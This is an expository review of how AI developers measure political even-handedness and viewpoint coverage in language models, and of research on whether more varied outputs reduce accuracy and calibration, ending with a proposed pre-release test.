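Developers' own tests of political bias mostly measure something other than how well an answer covers different views. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair approaches the same topic from opposing sides, such as by requesting a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. A model is even-handed on a pair if it helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A separate score records how often replies acknowledge opposing views. The published results are for models of late 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies.

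| Model | Even-handedness | Replies that acknowledge opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. The columns differ because a model can be even-handed by writing equally good one-sided essays for whichever side a user requests. This is a form of steerable pluralism, and a high score doesn't show that the model will give several views when asked an open question.

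Requiring similar evidence for both sides of a pair could also reward false balance. If research clearly favours one side, an accurate model will have less evidence to give for the other. As written, Anthropic's guidelines for Claude avoid this problem because they require factual accuracy and call for multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. But the even-handedness score is an average over all pairs and doesn't separate those where the evidence favours one side.

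Graders can also disagree about vague replies. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 graded part of the test as a check on Claude's grading. It sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed about it. This difference between the graders affected Llama 4's score most. A developer who wants to discourage empty hedging has to tell the grader to fail such replies.

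OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) deals with settled questions more directly. A grader scores answers to about 500 questions for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- giving political opinions as the model's own;
- covering the sides unevenly;
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

Uneven coverage counts as a fault only where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for one side. A model therefore loses no marks for stating a settled fact plainly, but the grader has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. On a scale where 0 means no bias, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, particularly those written from a liberal standpoint.

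Both companies tested mainly American politics in English. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages. It used a grading method like Anthropic's on 12,318 pairs of texts for and against, and found that 14.5% were uneven. The worst topics were gender, immigration and climate change, with only 60% to 75% of pairs even-handed, and the imbalance was in the same direction in every model. The climate texts argued about environmental policies, so the need to be accurate about climate science doesn't justify uneven pairs on that topic.

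They also measured where each neutral text fell between the same model's texts for and against. This position depended much more on the language of the prompt than on the choice of model. The wording of the request within one language mattered even more, accounting for 88% of the total variation. A single "neutral" answer is therefore weak evidence of a model's position, and a developer needs to test many phrasings in each language that users speak.

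### Who decides which views are reasonable

Every coverage target depends on a list of acceptable views, and critics object that somebody has to choose them. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) argues that real neutrality is impossible, because giving every opinion an equal chance could violate constitutions or human rights. Popularity alone isn't enough to make a view acceptable, since a society can widely accept a position that denies some of its members their rights.

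Whoever writes the list also chooses how many views it contains. Suppose some supporters of car-free streets with exemptions want the exemptions for deliveries, and the rest want them for residents. If the list counts these as two views, a model that leaves out both misses two views instead of one, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting views by the number of people who hold them reduces this problem, but then leaving out a small minority's view counts for little.

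The best reply is that a model without an explicit list still has limits. *POW* (2025) tested which political positions models would argue for. Most wouldn't or couldn't argue for authoritarian positions, left or right, or for ones that combined right-wing economics with social liberalism. They were more willing to present more extreme left-liberal views. Users can't inspect or challenge limits that come from training data and raters' habits.

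People can at least criticise an explicit list of views. A developer can publish which population the list comes from, what share of people must hold a view for it to qualify, and why any views were excluded. Those reasons should distinguish false views from harmful ones and merely rare ones, because people can check against evidence whether a view is false but will dispute whether it is harmful. OvertonBench's lists come from Americans, so a developer would need new ones for users in India or Brazil. The developer still has to judge where to draw the line, but publishing these details lets the people affected see who made that judgement.

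### Whether a model should change its stance between users

Distributional and steerable pluralism have a different problem. If a model sampled a political position for each user, two neighbours could ask the same question about a referendum and get opposite recommendations purely by chance. If it inferred the position from the user's background, it could reinforce stereotypes and tell people what they already believe.

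*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) gives evidence for the second worry. It compared models' answers with the range of claims in real online discussions. The answers consistently covered less of that range when the model had information about the user's beliefs. So people with firm opinions, who might gain most from seeing other views, saw fewer of them.

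For ordinary questions, Overton pluralism resolves much of this objection, because everyone can receive the same range of views. Distributional pluralism is then reserved for simulations, where nobody takes a sampled position as advice. Steering is defensible when the user asks for it, as a student might when they have to defend one side in a debate. Wu and Bodhwani add that a steered answer should match what the people concerned actually say, not merely change, and that a test can establish this only with independent human evidence.

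The facts should stay the same in every case. The US government's principles for the language models it adopts require truthful answers to factual requests, and *ConsistencyAI* (2025) takes this to mean that these answers shouldn't depend on who is asking. A developer can check both the facts and the range of views by asking the same questions with and without a sentence that reveals the user's opinion. The factual claims should be identical, and revealing the opinion shouldn't reduce the number of views covered.

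## Testing whether wider output costs truth

A model's factual claims shouldn't depend on who is asking, but a model is often unsure of the facts. Suppose a user asks whether a minor composer was born in town A or town B. The model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%, and it is well calibrated, so the likelier option is right in 70% of such cases. A diversity constraint could make the model sometimes answer A and sometimes B.

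### Varied answers and stated odds

The table compares four ways of answering. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability an answer gives to A and the truth, which counts as 1 if A is right and 0 if B is. Lower scores are better. A flat statement counts as a probability of 100%.

| What the model does | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says A | 70% | 0.30 |
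| Says A 70% of the time and B 30% | 58% | 0.42 |
| Says A and B equally often | 50% | 0.50 |
| Always says "probably A, about 70%, otherwise B" | 70% for the town it favours | 0.21 |

Sampling in proportion to belief is right 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. If p is the probability of the likelier of two answers, sampling loses

(1 − p)(2p − 1)

compared with always giving that answer. The loss is 12 points at p = 0.7 and about one point at p = 0.99, and it never exceeds 12.5 points.

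If a model tells a hundred people the odds of A and B, they all get the same information, including the uncertainty, and no randomness is needed. If it samples an answer for each person instead, about 70 are firmly told A and 30 are firmly told B. The argument for sampling is that somebody is always right, whereas if all hundred hear A, there is a 30% chance that all of them are misled together. But none of them can tell who is right unless they compare answers or look the fact up.

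Researchers who use models to simulate people can also read the model's probabilities directly. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) estimated the market share of Pampers nappies from 1,000 runs. At a temperature of 1, averaging the model's choices gave nearly the same share as averaging its probabilities, but the choices varied much more from run to run than the probabilities did.

At a temperature of 1, averaging the model's choices gave nearly the same share as averaging its probabilities, but the choices varied much more from run to run.

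Stated odds are accurate only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A model that always gives 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 30 percentage points.

### Language generation as a game

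Not knowing a composer's birthplace is a small case of a general problem. A model learns from examples of valid text and has to produce new text without a full list of what is valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, turned this into a game:

1. Both players know a list of candidate languages, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end. Each language is an infinite set of strings.
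2. An adversary secretly picks one of them as the target. Strings in the target are valid and all others are invalid.
3. At each step the adversary reveals a string from the target. It can choose the order, but every string in the target has to appear eventually.
4. The generator replies with a string that the adversary has not yet revealed. Nobody tells the generator whether its reply is valid.

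The generator succeeds "in the limit" if, after some finite step, all its replies are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every such list. This was surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that a player who must name the target, rather than just produce strings from it, fails on most interesting lists.

The algorithm takes candidate languages that contain every example so far and arranges some of them in a chain, each contained in the one before. The target eventually joins this chain. From then on, any language further down the chain lies inside the target, so its strings are safe to use. But the algorithm may have to keep moving to smaller languages, because it never identifies the target.

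Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity and breadth, where breadth means covering the full range of valid strings. Early on, the generator draws on too large a language and produces invalid strings, which they compare to hallucination. Later its strings are valid but may come from an ever smaller part of the target language, which they compare to mode collapse. They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this tension.

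### Why a valid generator stays narrow

Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, answered with an example in which the strings are integers. One candidate language contains all the integers. Each of the others contains every integer from some integer −i upwards, so the language for i = 2 is −2, −1, 0, 1 and so on.

Suppose the adversary has revealed 4, −2 and 7. The target could start at −2, at −3 or at any lower number, or it could have no lowest number. A cautious generator produces only numbers above −2, which are all valid. But if the target is all the integers, the generator's range leaves out infinitely many valid numbers at every step. A bold generator treats every integer as valid, so it misses nothing, but if the target starts at −2, infinitely many of the numbers it might produce are invalid.

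A generator could start cautiously and widen its output after it has seen enough negative numbers. The adversary can defeat any such rule. It reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if the target started at 0. If the generator never narrows its range to fit that target, the adversary continues this way forever and the generator fails. If the generator does narrow its range, the adversary reveals −1 and counts upwards again, as if the target started at −1. Once the generator narrows its range to fit the new target, the adversary reveals −2 and repeats the procedure without end.

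In the second case the adversary eventually reveals every integer, so the target was all the integers. Yet the generator kept returning to ranges that contained only finitely many negative numbers. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that no algorithm can avoid this failure, even if it may use randomness and has to succeed only slightly more than half the time.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved a result that covers many more lists. In their version the examples are random draws from the target, and they define two requirements:

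- A generator is consistent if, as the examples accumulate, the probability that it can produce anything invalid or already seen falls to zero.
- It has breadth if the probability that it can produce every unseen valid string rises to one.

They prove that if naming the target is impossible for a given list, no generator of a very general kind can meet both requirements for that list. This kind includes every system that writes one token at a time.

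The proof shows that a player could use a generator that was both consistent and broad to work out the target. The strings such a generator could produce would be exactly the unseen valid ones. The player could therefore test whether an unseen string is valid by checking whether the generator can produce it, and with enough of these checks could work out the target. That is impossible for these lists, so no such generator can exist for them.

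The strength of the result depends on how breadth is defined. One example is a list containing the language of all integers and, for each integer, the language that omits only that one. Charikar and Pabbaraju show that breadth as Kalavasis and colleagues define it is impossible for this list. But a generator that outputs 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on covers the whole target with at most one mistake, so it meets a weaker definition that counts earlier replies towards coverage.

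### What negative examples change

The game becomes much easier if the generator also sees invalid strings marked as invalid. In the integer example, the generator can assume that every integer is valid until it sees one that isn't. If the target starts at −2, the adversary eventually has to show −3 as invalid, and the generator can then exclude −3 and everything below it. If the target is all the integers, no invalid number ever appears, and the assumption is correct.

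Kalavasis and colleagues show that a model can be both consistent and broad for any countable collection of languages if it learns from both valid and invalid examples. They suggest that feedback after pretraining has a similar effect, because it identifies wrong outputs and so lets the model produce a wide range of others.

This fits RLVR reasonably well, since a program rejects wrong answers. It fits preference training less well, because a rater may reject an answer only because they preferred another. Raters also tend to prefer typical text. If they reject a true but unusual answer, this is like marking −3 as invalid when the target is all the integers, and the generator would wrongly avoid everything from −3 down. Feedback can protect breadth only if it distinguishes false answers from unfamiliar ones.

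### Allowing a limited rate of errors

Later work measures partial breadth as a density. It lists the target's strings in a fixed order and calculates what share of the first n the generator ever produces, as n grows. An algorithm by Kleinberg and Fan Wei reaches a density of one half for every numbered list, with only finitely many mistakes. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal the other half first. This is compatible with the theorem because the theorem concerns what a generator could produce at a given moment, while density counts everything it produces over an endless game.

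Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the generator keep making mistakes forever, as long as the long-run share of replies that are mistaken stays below a limit. For every limit, they construct a collection of languages that a generator can handle at that error rate but no lower. Each collection contains too many languages to number in a list, even an infinite one.

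They also found that allowing more errors does not always increase breadth. In one of their collections, a generator can eventually stop making mistakes but covers a vanishing share of the target, and no error rate raises that share above zero. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that makes more mistakes produces a wider range of output.

Panigrahi and colleagues point out that error rates can mislead when replies are repeated. A generator that gives one valid string 99 times and one invalid string once is wrong in 1% of its replies, but half of its distinct replies are wrong. The same can happen with a language model that repeats a safe answer and occasionally gives a false one.

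Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, rank strings by preference and count a string towards density only if the generator produces it by its deadline. They find that any generator that eventually stops making mistakes has a density of zero on some lists, whatever the deadlines. A density of one half is possible again if the generator may keep making mistakes at a rate that falls towards zero and the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank.

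Suppose the string ranked i has to appear by step i², so the hundredth string is due by step 10,000. The error rate then has to fall more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, 1/√t is 1% at step 10,000 and 0.1% at step one million. The generator has to occasionally output strings that might be invalid, because a string's deadline may pass before the examples confirm that it is valid.

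### From the game to real models

These theorems describe what happens in the limit against the worst possible adversary. They give no error rate for a model with a finite amount of training, so they don't show that a particular diversity constraint will make a particular model less truthful. Kalavasis and colleagues list the exact trade-off between breadth and errors as an open problem.

Their definitions also depend on which strings a generator can produce, however rarely. An ordinary language model gives every token a probability above zero, so without a sampling cutoff it can produce any string. By those definitions, it already has complete breadth and no consistency. Developers care about how often it produces each answer, which the definitions don't measure.

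Many practical requests are also easier than the game. There are only fifty US states, and a model can learn them all. It can also look up a fact or say that it doesn't know, while the generator in the game has to give a valid or invalid reply at every step. The theorems explain why examples of good text alone may not be enough, but a developer has to test a real model to measure how much a constraint reduces its truthfulness.

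### Raising the temperature

The easiest experiment is to change the sampling temperature and keep everything else fixed. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) did this with four recent open-weight models and 1,094 questions, at temperatures 0 and 1. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points for any model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the share was 15.81% at temperature 0 and 16.00% at temperature 1.

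Larger studies also find that temperature usually has little effect on accuracy. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) covers 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A temperature of 0 gave the highest accuracy in 60% of them, and a higher temperature did in the rest. With documents of 32,000 tokens, the median gap between the best and worst temperature was about 2 points, while the gap between the best and worst model was over 70. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination in longer conversations, also found a negligible effect.

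In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores for similarity to the reference answer changed by no more than 0.02 between temperatures of 0 and 1. But the score of Falcon-7B, an older model, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

These results are weaker evidence that diversity is safe than they seem. Raising the temperature to as much as 1 often adds little variety to an instruction-trained model's answers, as GPT-4o's nearly fixed answers showed. A model that assigned probabilities of 70% and 30% to two answers, and was right to do so, would lose 12 points of accuracy by sampling from them instead of always choosing the likelier one. Changes of less than one point suggest that most of these models gave much the same answers at both settings, so the experiments hardly tested what happens when answers vary.

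### Training for varied answers

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, raised diversity through training to help detect false answers. Their detection method samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. A model that answers "Toronto", "Montreal" and "Vancouver" when asked for the capital of Canada is probably guessing. The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake. In a pilot with Llama 3, all ten samples were identical for about 12% of the false answers.

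As a remedy, they fine-tuned models on several wordings of each correct answer. They also tried DPO, with a list of varied wordings as the preferred response and a repetitive list as the rejected one. The training therefore rewarded variety only in wording, not in the facts. The table shows accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

| Model | Before | Ordinary SFT | SFT on varied wordings | DPO for varied wordings |
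|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 62.0% | 62.8% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.3% | 55.5% | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 48.0% | 51.8% | 58.8% |

SFT on varied wordings lowered accuracy by up to 8.5 points (first and third columns), but ordinary SFT, with one wording per answer, lowered it more in every case. The loss therefore came from the fine-tuning, and the varied wordings reduced it. DPO caused no loss. On the other two datasets, SFT on varied wordings changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +2.7 points. Every reported accuracy is consistent with a test of 400 questions, and with so few, differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

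The extra variety did expose more false answers. Li and colleagues set the detection threshold so that 80% of correct answers passed. On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, the share of false answers that also passed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% after supervised fine-tuning on varied wordings. Although the training had varied only the wording, the models' answers differed more in meaning when they were wrong than when they were right.

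The fine-tuned models did better than models whose variety came from higher temperatures or other changes to decoding. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) likewise found that higher temperatures produced more varied answers without consistently improving detection, because some of the variation was unrelated to error.

Two limits matter for a developer who wants to use such a model directly. The researchers judged correctness on an answer sampled at temperature 0.05, so the results don't show how often a user would get a wrong answer at an ordinary temperature. The alarm also relies on each question having one right answer. If a question has several, the alarm can flag a range of correct answers as uncertainty.

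### Entropy and confidence in reward training

Reward training tends to make a model overconfident. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with GRPO and compared the average log-probability per token of its correct and incorrect answers. Before training, correct answers were generally more probable. Training raised the probability of both and narrowed the gap, so the model's probabilities became less useful for telling whether an answer was correct.

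They then repeated the training with entropy weights of −0.001, 0.001 and 0.002. The negative weight, which penalises entropy, made the overconfidence worse. The positive weights reduced it, the larger one by more. The diversity constraint improved honesty here in the limited sense that the model's probabilities reflected its errors better.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) attributes the overconfidence to the reward and argues that, without an entropy term, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct answer. This claim is too strong, because a model that spreads its probability over several correct answers earns the same reward, although training tends to narrow the set of answers.

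The relationship between entropy and accuracy varied by task. Jin and colleagues calculated rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy during training, and found −0.89 on LiveCodeBench (a programming test), 0.63 on IFEval and 0.09 on a set of competition maths problems. Entropy and skill both change during training, so these correlations don't prove that one caused the other, but they show that a developer who tests a maths model only on maths could miss a loss elsewhere.

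Token probabilities also differ from the confidence a user reads. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to state their confidence as a number after they reason, and scores both the answer and the number. The reward uses a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which a model does best on average by reporting its real belief. In the composer example, stating the real belief of 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, while stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30. In the paper's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, but this method improved it and kept accuracy high.

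*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses entropy, a measure of how much a model's possible answers vary, to set the targets for training the model to state its uncertainty. On a test set drawn from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, training cut the calibration error from 42.0% to 7.2%. On school maths problems from outside the training data, the error fell from 32.2% to 3.2%, but it was 33.3% for a version trained with the Brier score. Variation among a model's possible answers can therefore be useful as a measurement, even if each user receives only one answer with an honest statement of confidence.

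### Variety inside the network

Diversity inside a model can also reduce errors without making its output more varied. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, ran several parallel streams through one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each stream had its own small set of trained weights, and a penalty discouraged the streams from representing the input in the same way. The model combined the streams into a single output.

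The reasoning resembles that behind a varied investment portfolio. If P streams each have an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² [(1 − ρ)/P + ρ]

Averaging four streams with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to 0.25 of the original. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 0.625, and if all the streams make the same errors, averaging doesn't reduce it.

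The researchers report that this reduced hallucination by 14.6% on average over six tests, and by up to 25.6%. The table shows the best result for some of their tasks, compared with a single stream.

| Task | Best number of streams | Score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, summaries | 4 | 0.502 | +25.6% |
| HaluEval, questions | 4 | 0.451 | +23.4% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 2 | 0.442 | +9.5% |
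| TriviaQA | 1 | 0.192 | none |
| PopQA | 1 | 0.111 | none |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 0.066 | none |

The 25.6% is a relative rise in the benchmark score, from 0.400 to 0.502. The error rate fell from 60% to about 50%, or by roughly a sixth. In HaluEval, a model judges whether a text contains a hallucination, and guessing would score about 0.5 on an even mix of yes and no answers. The gain is real, but this very small model still does no better than guessing.

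More streams did not help with knowledge retrieval. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar expected this because the method adds no new knowledge. If no stream contains a composer's birthplace, combining them can't supply it. The benefit was about twice as large for tasks that require staying faithful to a given text as for factual ones.

More diversity did not always produce a larger improvement. With four streams, the version whose streams were least alike improved by 4.9%, while a version with more similar streams improved by 12.8%. The second version applied the extra weights only to the attention layers, so their placement probably mattered more than the amount of diversity. All the experiments used one model with half a billion parameters, so the gains may not carry over to a large assistant.

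### A test to run before release

A developer can measure whether a diversity requirement makes answers less accurate, and by how much, by running the same prompts with and without it. The two versions of the model should otherwise have the same training data, instructions and sampling settings. The prompts should include factual, contested and creative requests, because the requirement can improve answers to one kind and worsen answers to another.

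| Prompts | Accuracy | Consistency | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, including some questions that have no known answer | The share of all sampled answers that are right | The same facts in every sample and for every phrasing | Close to the share of answers that are right |
| Contested | Correct facts, and no views that lack real supporters | The same facts and a similar range of views for every user | Firm on settled facts, open on questions of value |
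| Creative | Correct details where the user asks for real people or events | Every sample follows the user's instructions, while the ideas vary | No invented source or event presented as real |

The grader should score answers as users will receive them. The factual test of verbalized sampling didn't do this, because it scored only the top answer in each list. Ten samples per prompt are enough to reveal many inconsistencies. The developer should report the error rate over all samples and also over distinct answers, so that a safe answer repeated nine times doesn't hide a false one.

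Using the same questions for both versions makes small losses in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose each version answers 1,000 questions once, with an accuracy of about 70%. If the versions answer different questions, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 4 points. If they answer the same questions and only 5% of the results change between versions, the margin falls to about 1.4 points.

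Accuracy and calibration need separate limits. Suppose a model says "A, 70% sure" in 70% of its answers and "B, 30% sure" in the rest, and both confidence levels are correct. It would pass a calibration test, but its answers would be right only 58% of the time, compared with 70% if it always said A. A model that always said A and claimed to be certain would pass an accuracy test despite being overconfident.

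For calibration, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a rule that developers could adapt:

ECE(new model) ≤ ECE(reference model) + δ

ECE is the expected calibration error on factual questions kept out of training, and δ is the largest increase the developer will accept. If the unconstrained version has an error of 8% and δ is 2 percentage points, the constrained version fails if its error exceeds 10%. The developer should choose δ, and a similar limit for accuracy, before seeing the results.

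The pattern of failures helps show what went wrong. If accuracy falls only on factual prompts, the constraint is probably affecting requests that have one right answer, and the developer can restrict it to requests that call for variety. If the facts also change across answers to contested questions, the constraint is varying the evidence along with the opinions. If accuracy holds but the model's stated confidence no longer matches it, the developer should retrain the confidence statements and repeat the whole test, since that training can change the answers too.
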